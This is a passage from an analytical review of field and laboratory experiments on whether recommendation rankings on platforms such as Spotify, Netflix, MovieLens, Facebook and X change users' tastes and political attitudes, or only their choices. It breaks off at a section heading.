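- It could stop updating some users' profiles when the experiment starts. Comparing long-treated with newly treated users who all have frozen profiles isolates the change in people, but only the change that a feed with no ability to adapt produces. A feed that adapts might change them more.
- It could erase both groups' profiles when the post-period begins. The first recommendations would then be alike on average, but the profiles would start to diverge with the first click, so only the earliest choices are a clean comparison.
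- It could show everyone the same list in the same order, which takes the profiles out of the choice altogether.

Each of these works only if the service controls every record that affects the feed, including records such as follow lists. Profile swaps also require that the borrowed profile suit the listener as well as her own would have under the other ranking. If it suits her poorly, she may play less of everything for that reason alone.

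### The sleep reminders

The Chinese campaign in which celebrities told late-night viewers to go to bed in effect had eight weeks of measurement after the treatment ended. During those weeks, the platform no longer boosted the campaign and applied the same ranking rules to everyone, but the treated users' profiles contained their reactions to the campaign.

The headline increases during the campaign, 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in total use, are intention-to-treat effects, so they average over everyone assigned to the boost, whether or not they saw a reminder. Only 18.48% of the treated group had a reminder in their feeds, against 2.26% of the control group, because the boost raised a video's score without guaranteeing it a place and some people were asleep at the time. Dividing the effects by the 16.22-point difference gives the effect on people who saw a reminder because of their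 assignment, which Luo and colleagues put at 92.85% for late-night use and 13.51% for total use.

A clip of under thirty seconds therefore nearly doubled these viewers' late-night use for a week. It is difficult to believe that the clip did this unaided. The effects then faded, but at different speeds. The figures below are intention-to-treat effects calculated by week, which differ a little from the daily ones above:

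| | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.82% | +6.93% | +4.95% | +4.80% | +3.60% |
| Total use | +2.07% | +0.86% | +0.94% | +0.85% | Not significant |

Luo and colleagues explain the persistence with a model in which viewers' tastes never change. The system starts with an estimate of how much celebrity content a viewer wants and revises the feed only when new evidence moves that estimate far enough. For example, the system might estimate 2% when the viewer wants 6%. It shows her so little celebrity content that her ordinary viewing would raise the estimate by only a tenth of the gap, or 0.4 points. If the threshold is 1 point, the feed stays the same. The campaign produces better evidence, which raises the estimate by half the gap, or 2 points, so the system doubles her share of celebrity content to 4%. She then watches more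 of it because the feed is closer to what she already wanted.

The best evidence for this is the pattern of changes in the feed. After the campaign, the kinds of video that had previously appeared more often in celebrity fans' feeds tended to gain a larger share of the treated group's recommendations (*p* < 0.001). People also played recommended videos at a higher rate, but that increase had no significant relation to celebrity content (*p* = 0.23). Luo and colleagues argue that if the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, people's willingness to watch should have increased mainly for related videos.

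A system that had just detected an unmet demand for celebrities might be expected to supply more of them, but celebrity entertainment gained only 0.58% in the eight weeks after the campaign, rising from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.04%. Games gained 3.89%, from 3.92% to about 4.07%. More late-night viewing could also explain the increase in games. If people watch more gaming and anime videos at two in the morning than at noon, any increase in late-night viewing will raise those categories' share of the day's total.

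Luo and colleagues also expected the system to learn most from the campaign about users who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, since its predictions for users at either extreme would already have been confident. They divided users into five groups by earlier exposure to this content. The share of celebrity recommendations rose by 1.13% and 1.71% in the second- and third-highest groups, by 0.62% in each of the two lowest, and hardly at all in the highest. The increases followed the predicted pattern, but none of the differences from the highest group was statistically significant.

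Live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking did not affect, provide a third piece of evidence. Treated users watched no more of them than the control group did, so the celebrities do not seem to have made people fonder of the app as a whole. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out such a change.

They also cannot rule out a narrower one. A person who stays up until three every night for a week may find it harder to fall asleep at midnight the week after. That would be state dependence in the viewer, and its effect would be concentrated in the small hours, as this one was. If the system had instead learned a better profile of the viewer, the feed should have become more attractive at lunchtime too, although the system takes account of the time of day and may have applied what it learned mainly at night. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would lead people to repeat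 their old viewing and would not rearrange their feeds. But a habit and a change in the viewer's profile can occur together and reinforce each other.

The experiment is strong evidence that a brief change in ranking can have effects that outlast it by two months. Discovered demand is probably part of the reason, but the experiment does not settle whether tastes also changed. The platform could have tested this further by leaving the campaign week's data out of some treated users' profiles. If their late-night use had dropped back at once, the profile would have been responsible, and if it had stayed high, the viewers themselves would have changed, though perhaps only in their bedtimes and not in their tastes.

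The true effect on the system may have been larger than the estimates, because both groups share one recommender. If treated users' reactions improved the platform's general model or made certain videos more popular, the control group's feeds changed in the same direction. Luo and colleagues expect this spillover to be small, since only a tenth of users received the boost. In a test on half of a service's users, spillover could hide much more of the true effect.

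### Lost cookies and lost users

Measuring carry-over requires knowing who had which treatment months ago. Google's experiments assigned treatments to cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Microsoft advises its experimenters to use cookies only for short tests, because someone who deletes them can be assigned to the other group on her next visit.

People with several devices cause a similar problem. Suppose everyone splits their searches equally between a laptop and a phone, and each device has an even chance of getting the extra ads. Half of the phones are treated, so owners of treated laptops get the extra ads on an average of 75% of their searches, and owners of untreated laptops get them on 25%. The groups' exposure differs by half the intended amount, so if learning is proportional to exposure, a true effect of −10% will be measured as −5%. The understatement can be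 larger in practice. In simulations based on real advertising tests, Facebook (2016) found that assigning cookies instead of people understated the effects by a factor of about three.

Analysts can reduce this problem by including only cookies that existed when the experiment began, but this limits the study to people who seldom clear their browsers, who may not be typical. Hohnhold and colleagues considered whether ads blindness might be a quirk of long-lived cookies. They thought this unlikely because ad quality predicted the size and direction of the effect, and there is no reason for it to predict tracking errors.

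A service that requires people to log in can follow them for years, but only until they leave. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, list survivorship among the main dangers of long tests, and warn that such problems can account for more of a result than the treatment does. When some users leave, the change in who remains can easily look like a change in taste. Suppose half of the 10,000 listeners in each group would rate jazz at 80 out of 100 and the other half at 40, for an average of 60. If the treatment is a jazz-heavy ranking and it drives away 1,000 of the listeners who rate jazz at 40, the remaining 9,000 give an average rating of 62.2, although no one's taste has changed.

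Simionato and colleagues show what the same mistake can cost a company. They took two weeks of click records from 41,768 users and added the simulated effects of putting an advertisement between streams, which won extra clicks at first but also drove people away. Judged by the first week, the change raised their click measure by 0.32. The estimated long-term effect among remaining users was close to zero (0.02). They then estimated the total value still to come from each user:

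remaining value = sum over future days of (clicks per active user × share of users still active)

By this measure the treated group was worse off by 0.70, because so many of its members had gone.

When the outcome is clicks or hours, an analyst can keep departed users in the data and count them as zero. The sleep-reminder study followed the same 200,000 people every week, so departures can't explain its results. An analyst can't count missing ratings as zero, because people who cancel a music subscription still have tastes in music. A company that wants to know whether its ranking changed those tastes has to survey former subscribers too, and they have little reason to respond.

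### Rankings that aim further ahead

Experiments by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans showed that simulated recommenders optimized for long-term reward can learn to shift users' tastes. A service could test this on real people by giving some users a ranking model trained on their next click and others one trained on whether they return weeks later. After several months, it would show both groups the same items and ask for ratings.

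It is unclear whether any company has published a test of a recommender that keeps measuring users after treatment ends. Spotify's podcast experiment compared listening over 60 days under a long-term ranking and the existing one. This shows how well each ranking held people's attention, but not how it affected their tastes. Pinterest's reward for return visits is also based on what users do on the service, not on their tastes.

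In 2011 Google changed the formula that decides which search ads appear, and in what order, to include the long-term effect of showing each ad. The new formula gave more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. Hohnhold and colleagues report that their long-term studies, which used post-treatment measurements, were crucial both in prompting the change and in evaluating it.

Google was now choosing ads partly for their influence on how people would behave later, which is the kind of incentive that worries Carroll and colleagues. Here the incentive favoured better ads, because people who saw bad ones learned to ignore all ads. Video and music services can't rely on the same protection, because a listener whose taste drifts towards whatever the service has most of keeps playing music, and the company sees no drop in clicks.

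Return visits are also only one way to define the long term. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) uses "long-term user value" to describe a ranking that serves people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences, which a platform could learn by asking them. An experiment could add a third group whose recommendations are trained on this objective. If training on return visits works mainly by improving selection, listeners from all three groups should rate the same tracks about equally when the experiment ends. If it works by making people easier to please, listeners from the return-visit group should rate the service's most common kinds of music higher than the other groups do.

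## Experiments on taste in music, film and shopping

Experiments on podcasts, films, television and music help to separate three reasons why people might choose differently under a different ranking. The ranking may make different items easy to find (availability), change what people know about the items (information), or change how much people like them (taste).

### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. It ran for two weeks from 18 April 2019. All the users saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For about half, a neural network chose the ten using their music listening and demographic details. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group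 and country. The row disappeared once a user played or followed any podcast.

The table shows the effect of the personalized row compared with the popular row. "Home" is the screen where the row appeared, and "elsewhere" covers parts of the app that the experiment did not change, such as search and the user's own library.

| | Whole app | Home | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who played a podcast | +36.3% | +59.2% | +12.6% |
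| Podcast plays per user | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Variety within each listener's podcasts | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% | +14.0% | No significant change |

The increase in plays came entirely from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. People who would have played one whichever row they saw played slightly fewer podcasts when the row was personalized.

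Holtz and colleagues measured variety by the Shannon entropy of the categories a person listened to:

entropy = −Σ (share of category *c*) × ln(share of category *c*)

Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits her plays evenly between comedy and true crime scores 0.69. But podcasts can carry several category tags, and a show with four tags counts as a quarter of a play in each category, so a single play of that show scores 1.39. Part of the fall in variety may therefore have occurred only because the personalized row contained shows with fewer tags.

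Better selection can explain the difference, but the presence of podcasts on the home screen can't, because both groups had a row of them in the same place. Spotify chose the shows before the experiment began and did not update them, and a user's first click came before any podcast on the service could have changed her taste. The extra first plays are therefore good evidence of latent preferences that users' music listening had helped to reveal.

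The effects elsewhere in the app are harder to explain. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalized recommendations may influence what people seek out for themselves, and potentially their preferences. But, as with "organic" music listening on Spotify, plays elsewhere in the app may include shows that people first found through a recommendation and then saved.

Holtz and colleagues kept measuring until mid-July. The differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some vanished, both on the home screen and elsewhere, as one would expect if nobody's taste had changed. But the test was weak. The amount of podcast content on the home screen varied considerably in those months, so people with a new taste for podcasts may have had few prompts to act on it. The exposure was also slight, since users who tried podcasts because of the personalized row played an average of only 1.5 during the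 two weeks.

Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that found different effects on variety. Introducing a recommender left the variety of each customer's purchases unchanged or raised it, but made purchases less diverse overall. For example, four shoppers who each bought a different product might all end up buying the same two. The results may differ because Lee and Hosanagar counted products while Holtz and colleagues counted categories, or because the algorithms and settings differed.

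### Showing a film and recommending it

To separate availability from information, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, randomized films instead of people. They worked with MovieLens, the film-rating site, which recommends films but does not stream them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. They then assigned the films in each group at random:

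- One film could appear among the "top picks" on the user's home page.
- Another could appear only in a survey, which showed its title and poster but not its predicted rating.
- The third was a control, which appeared in neither place.

The main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months. They watched 1.2% of the control films. Appearing in the survey raised that figure to 1.4%, while eligibility for recommendation raised it to 3.0%. Reminding people that a film exists therefore seems to account for a small part of the effect of recommendation.

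The survey also asked what rating users expected to give each unseen film and how sure they were. Users were more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. When they had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectation towards the site's prediction. Recommendations also raised the chance that users visited a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%, whereas the survey had no such effect. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), reports that the effect of information was particularly strong among less experienced users.

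The comparison probably understates the effect of being shown a film. A recommended film appeared on the home page with a link to its details, while the survey offered no link and users may have hurried through it. Some of the 1.6-point gap between recommended and surveyed films could come from this more prominent display, but none of it can come from the ease of pressing "play", since users had to go elsewhere to watch any of the films.

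Aridor and colleagues assume that tastes are fixed, as in the learning model of Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, so they do not test whether tastes change. Consistent with that model, watching a film made users more certain about similar films, but a recommendation alone did not.

### What the Netflix experiment checks

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, the Netflix study, reports a much larger experiment with a narrower purpose. For five weeks, Netflix varied its recommendations in eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, it gave more space to one category, such as unscripted shows or films, and less to a random selection of other titles.

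The researchers wanted to know what people watch instead when a title becomes less prominent. They measured this with diversion ratios:

diversion to title *k* = increase in views of *k* ÷ total fall in views of the titles shown less

If the titles shown less lose 100 views and one series gains 8, the diversion ratio for that series is 8%. Some of the lost views do not move to any other Netflix title. The researchers fitted a statistical model of viewers' choices to data from users outside the eight groups. The correlation between the ratios it predicted and the measured ratios was 0.86.

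The model gives each title an appeal to each viewer:

appeal = (viewer's current taste · title's characteristics) + bonus if recommended + chance

The model calculates a viewer's current taste from everything she has watched, so her taste can change after each title. In the model, a recommendation adds only a bonus that lasts while the title is on display, so it can affect her later taste only by changing what she watches.

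The model also can't show whether watching something changed a viewer's taste or only revealed it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* explicitly prioritizes modelling how preferences evolve over separating state dependence from lasting differences between people. The experiment supports the model's predictions of where viewing shifts when the display changes, but it does not test the model's rule for turning viewing histories into tastes.

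The researchers used the model to estimate that replacing Netflix's system with an older kind of personalized algorithm would reduce engagement by 4%, and that recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%. People who receive a recommendation for a title are also much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who does not. The researchers attributed 51.3% of this difference to selection (these people were more likely to watch it anyway), 6.8% to the effect a recommendation would have on an average viewer, and 41.9% to targeting, meaning the extra effect on the people Netflix chose.

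Suppose a recommendation triples the odds of watching a title. It raises an average viewer's chance from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the chance of a viewer who already leans towards the title from 2% to 5.8%. The second viewer with the recommendation is 5.7 percentage points more likely to watch than the average viewer without it. Selection accounts for 1.9 of those points, the recommendation's effect on an average viewer for 0.2, and targeting for the other 3.6.

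In the model, each title's bonus is the same for every viewer. The large share attributed to targeting therefore comes from giving that bonus to people who were already closer to watching, and requires no change in anyone's taste. Viewers may differ in how readily they follow recommendations, but the model leaves this out. The bonus also combines availability with information, which the MovieLens experiment was designed to separate.

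### Predicted ratings that pull real ones

Many services show people a prediction of how much they will like an item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, tested whether such predictions affect the ratings people give after trying it. In the main part of their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a "predicted" rating, which the researchers had set at either 1.5 or 4.5 regardless of the person's taste. Average ratings were:

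| When viewers saw the prediction | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before watching, from a system described as being at an early stage | 2.83 | 3.08 |

Viewers who saw no prediction gave the episode an average rating of 3.22. Among those who saw an ordinary prediction before watching, viewers shown a high prediction rated the episode 0.70 points (0.71 SD) higher than viewers shown a low one. Everyone watched the same episode, so neither availability nor better selection can explain the difference.

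Two further experiments used a real recommender and altered its predicted ratings. In one, 197 people watched television shows chosen by the system. Average ratings differed by 0.52 points between people shown predictions raised by 1.5 points and people shown predictions lowered by the same amount, after controlling for the system's actual predictions. In the other, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or subtracted from the prediction moved their ratings by an average of 0.35 points in the same direction.

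The timing of the predictions in the first experiment helps to show whether they changed how much people liked the episode or only how they rated it. A prediction shown after the episode can't change how funny it was to watch, yet it affected ratings nearly as much as one shown beforehand. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that predictions probably influence people while they are deciding on a rating. With about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate additional effect on enjoyment. A late prediction might also have changed how people remembered the episode.

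The prediction's effect was small and not statistically significant when the researchers described the system as new and its prediction as tentative, which suggests that viewers treat a prediction as evidence rather than simply copying the number. Later laboratory work by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The effect arose partly because the prediction and the answer used compatible scales.

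Even if predictions change only the ratings people report, and not their tastes, they still affect the recommender. Suppose a service shows a reader a predicted rating of 4 for a joke she would have rated 3. If her rating shifts toward the prediction by 0.35 points per point of error, she gives the joke 3.35. The service's error then appears to be 0.65 instead of 1, and it stores a rating that overstates how much she likes such jokes.

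Anchoring also complicates the MovieLens results. Users whose expectations moved towards the site's prediction may have remembered the number from the home page and repeated it in the survey. But they also watched more of the recommended films, and a change in survey answers alone does not easily explain that.

### An hour of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, came closer to testing taste, because they chose the music and asked about attitudes before and after participants heard it. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 from Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not regularly listen to electronic music. The study lasted 12 weeks, but participants received music only in the middle four, as a three-minute mix every weekday, for a total of 20 mixes, or one hour of music. One group heard only trance, a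 fast and danceable style, while the other heard a different genre each day, from ambient to techno.

To measure openness, the researchers asked whether participants would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day, and scored the answers from 0 to 5. Between the start and a month after the last mix, the share scoring at least 3 rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group. But the median score was 4 throughout, and the change across all participants was not statistically significant at the end of the four weeks (*p* = 0.10) or a month later (*p* = 0.16).

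A timed word-sorting task measured whether people associated the names of electronic genres with pleasant or unpleasant words. The median score moved slightly towards neutral, from about 0.07 to 0.01 (*p* = 0.02), and was still close to neutral a month later. The changes in the varied group and the trance group did not differ significantly on either measure.

Beliefs about the genre changed more clearly. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music makes much use of acoustic instruments. After the mixes, only about half did. Opinion in the trance group, which had heard few such instruments, stayed much the same. The varied group was also more curious. After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks. A median of 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with 9 in the trance group, even though the varied group seems to have liked the mixes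 slightly less.

Porcaro and colleagues take the results as a sign that repeated exposure can make listeners more open to unfamiliar music, but the evidence is thin. Both groups heard electronic music, so changes common to both could have come from the mixes, from answering the same questions six times or from events outside the study. Only the comparison between varied music and trance is randomized, and the analysis covers 45 people in one group and 49 in the other. A comparison of groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 SD, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect of variety. People who strongly disliked electronic music were also unlikely to volunteer.

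### Availability, information or taste

The experiments differ in which explanations they can exclude:

| Experiment | Availability | Information | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify podcasts | Same catalogue and row, but different shows in the row | Not separated from selection | No clear lasting change, in a weak test |
| MovieLens | Partly separated by the survey-only films | Probably the larger part of the effect | Assumed fixed |
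| Netflix | Varied at random | Combined with availability | Allowed to change, but with no test of the cause |
| Predicted ratings | Excluded, since the researchers or their system chose the items | The displayed rating pulled people's answers | Lasting changes not measured |
| Electronic music | Excluded from the attitude questions | Beliefs about the genre changed | Small changes, with no group that went without the music |

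None of these experiments demonstrates an induced change in taste. The large ones recorded what people chose when shown different screens, and the small ones, which controlled what people saw or heard, covered an hour of music or less than an hour of television. Spotify could have combined the strengths of both kinds by playing everyone the same podcast clips in July, without showing predicted ratings, and asking how much they liked each one.

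### Knowing one's own taste

A recommender might also affect how well people know what they like. Rafieian and Zuo study this with a mathematical model and simulations in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*. Users in the model have fixed tastes but are unsure of them, and they learn by trying things. They can see some characteristics of a film, such as its genre, beforehand, but discover others only by watching it.

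The model compares a user who always follows a personalized recommender with one who explores alone. It measures regret, the gap in value between the best available choice and the one the user makes. If she would give the best film in a set 5 stars but picks one she would give 3.5, her regret is 1.5. A user who explores alone keeps making mistakes because, even if she knows her own taste perfectly, she can't know what a film is like before she sees it. The recommender can infer this from other people's ratings. In the model, its advantage in total regret grows in proportion to the number of choices, so following it is rational even for someone who finds searching effortless.

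Rafieian and Zuo then ran simulations with ratings from MovieLens users who had rated many films. For each user, they set aside 20 films she had rated, so that they could judge simulated choices by her real ratings. The recommender soon did better than a simulated user who knew her own preferences perfectly. But users who relied on it learned less about their preferences than those who explored. Rafieian and Zuo also calculated the regret each user would have if she had to choose without help, and it was higher for those who had relied on the recommender.

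The loss was fairly easy to reduce. When the simulated recommender was unavailable at random for a small share of choices, users learned almost as much as those who explored alone and gave up little of the benefit of good recommendations.

These results depend on how the simulated users learn. Each simulated user draws a guess about their own taste from the range they consider plausible, chooses the film that suits that guess and revises their beliefs after watching it. Real people may explore less without a recommender, in which case they would lose less by relying on one. They may also learn from recommendations in ways the model omits, as MovieLens users did when they looked up the films on their home pages.

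Poor self-knowledge could be mistaken for a change of taste, as with the listener whose playlist always put saxophone ballads next to piano trios. To test for this, a service could randomly withdraw recommendations from some users on some days for several months. It could then ask all users to choose tracks unaided from the same list and to rate both the tracks they chose and some they passed over. If users with uninterrupted recommendations made worse choices by their own ratings, but gave the same tracks the same ratings as other users did, they would have learned less about their tastes, but their tastes would not have changed.

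## Switching a platform's own ranking on or off

Unlike a paid break from Facebook, a chronological feed removes only the ranking. Researchers can assign feeds at random and then ask everyone the same political questions to test whether the ranking changes their attitudes. Political attitudes are not the same as a taste for certain posts, but they are closer to it than clicks are.

### Three months of altered feeds

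Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments of this kind on the two platforms around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months while others kept the usual ranking. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The table gives average shares of people's feeds and how those shares changed under the chronological order. Its figures come from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023).

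| Content | Share on Facebook | Change | Share on Instagram | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

People with the chronological feed also spent about 21% less time on the platforms than people with the ranked feed. The chronological group spent 37% more time than the average US user, and the ranked group spent 73% more. On Facebook, political posts made up a larger share of what the chronological group saw, but if people see posts in proportion to the time they spend, that group saw about 9% fewer political posts. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

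*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), led by the same researchers, removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Political news in these feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. These users also knew less about the news, probably because reshares also carry a lot of reliable news. Polarization did not change significantly.

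Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people's attitudes depend on hearing mostly from their own side. For about half of 23,377 Facebook users, they demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. On a typical day, the average person in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while the average person in the treated group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Sources with the opposite leaning rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of what users saw, and sources with no clear leaning rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%.

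Treated users engaged with a larger fraction of the like-minded posts they did see. Their taste for such posts may have grown, but the fraction could also rise if their tastes stayed fixed. If the demotion mostly removed posts that the ranking already scored low, the remaining posts were the ones that suited people best.

### How much the null results exclude

Nyhan and colleagues surveyed people after the election, while the altered feeds were still running. None of their eight main measures, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed measurably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth estimate was a 0.056 SD increase in how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates fitted their ideology. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction on all eight measures.

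Nyhan and colleagues' null result is informative because they estimate that their study could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as strong partisans and people with little digital experience, and none of 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. But the experiments removed features for people who were already using the platforms, so they could not show how those features had affected people earlier. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said they did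 not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, the platforms may have been around for too long, or people's other sources of information may have mattered.

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons. They warned that this might lower polarization less than increasing such content would raise it. They found no sign that the effects depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, though even recent members had already seen its ranked feed.

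Another limitation, raised by Milli and colleagues, is that an experiment on some users' feeds can't capture how ranking affects what everyone posts. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians may write more of them, and people with chronological feeds will see those posts too.

### Meta's emergency changes

Meta was also changing its ranking while the experiments ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) drew attention to 63 temporary "break-glass" changes in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* These changes were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The public does not know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did. So for part of the chronological-feed experiment, the control group saw feeds ranked by an emergency version of the algorithm.

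Using separate data on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower than the chronological feed's, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that the drop could account for much of this difference. As a rough calculation, if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the ordinary ranking would have shown a share about 32% lower than the chronological feed's, instead of 41%. The true correction could be smaller or larger, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop.

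The null results on attitudes still stand, but the emergency changes limit what they cover. Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking, and an ordinary ranking might have had more effect. They acknowledged in their original paper that the results could have differed under another ranking system.

A later exchange concerned Meta's influence over the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who had led another study in the same project, rejected a charge that recent studies had given industry partners control over the coding of variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes, and that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues did use a Facebook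 classifier to decide which sources were like-minded. But they had published their analysis plan before they had the data, the academics had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block publication. Those safeguards make it hard for a company to bury a result, but they don't prevent it from changing what the control group sees.

### Switching X's algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when people start or stop using a ranked feed. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people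 who completed the final survey, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological one, and about half of each group had been assigned to switch.

The study therefore contains two experiments. One compares people who switched the algorithm on with people who stayed on the chronological feed, and the other compares people who switched it off with people who kept it. These are intention-to-treat effects in SDs, and positive numbers for the four attitude measures mean more conservative answers:

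| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | +0.002 |

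All the attitude effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In the unadjusted figures, 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

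The effects of switching the ranking on and off clearly differ in size. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for switching off, which excludes a fall of that size. This comparison is needed because a significant effect and a nonsignificant one are not always reliably different.

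Because everyone ranked the same issues, the shift in policy priorities is good evidence that the platform's ranking induced a change relative to a chronological feed. The change may still be in beliefs more than in values, because someone who reads more posts about crime may conclude that there is more crime.

### New accounts on the follow list

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the top 100 posts in participants' algorithmic and chronological feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The share of liberal posts differed less, at 33.0% and 32.0%.

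People who switched the algorithm on began following some of the kinds of accounts it promoted. By the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists (0.18 SD). Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

The researchers also looked at what each person's chronological feed would contain after the seven weeks. This feed shows only posts from followed accounts, so any differences come from whom people follow, not from the ranking. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not.

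An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce the asymmetry. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that post equally often, and 10 of them belong to conservative activists, so activists' posts make up 10% of her chronological feed. She switches to the algorithm, which raises that share to 20%, and she follows 10 more activists. If she switches back, 20 of the 110 accounts in her chronological feed will belong to activists, and their share of posts will be 18%. Switching the algorithm on raised her exposure by 10 percentage points, but switching it off lowers it by only 2. If each point moves her attitudes by 0.01 SD, the effects are 0.10 SD and −0.02 SD, even though she responds to posts in the same way throughout.

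The feeds in the experiment fit this account. In a small sample of feeds at the end of the study, switching the algorithm on raised the share of conservative content by 0.35 SD, but switching it off did not change that share significantly. People who switched it off therefore kept seeing much of the content that may have influenced them.

However, no participant went through the whole sequence in the example. Those who switched the algorithm on were still using it when the study ended, and those who switched it off had started using it before the study began. The evidence that the algorithm changes follow lists therefore comes from a different group than the evidence that new follows remain after a return to the chronological feed. The researchers also did not test separately whether the new follows changed anyone's attitudes.

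Gauthier and colleagues suggest that follow lists also help to explain why switching off Meta's algorithm had no political effect. This is plausible for the chronological-feed experiment but less so for the one by Nyhan and colleagues, who demoted posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, including those a user already followed. Users therefore saw fewer such posts from their follow lists, yet their attitudes did not change. Perhaps earlier effects had lasted, such posts had never had much effect, or the posts people still saw were enough to maintain their views.

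### Who switched, and whether they did

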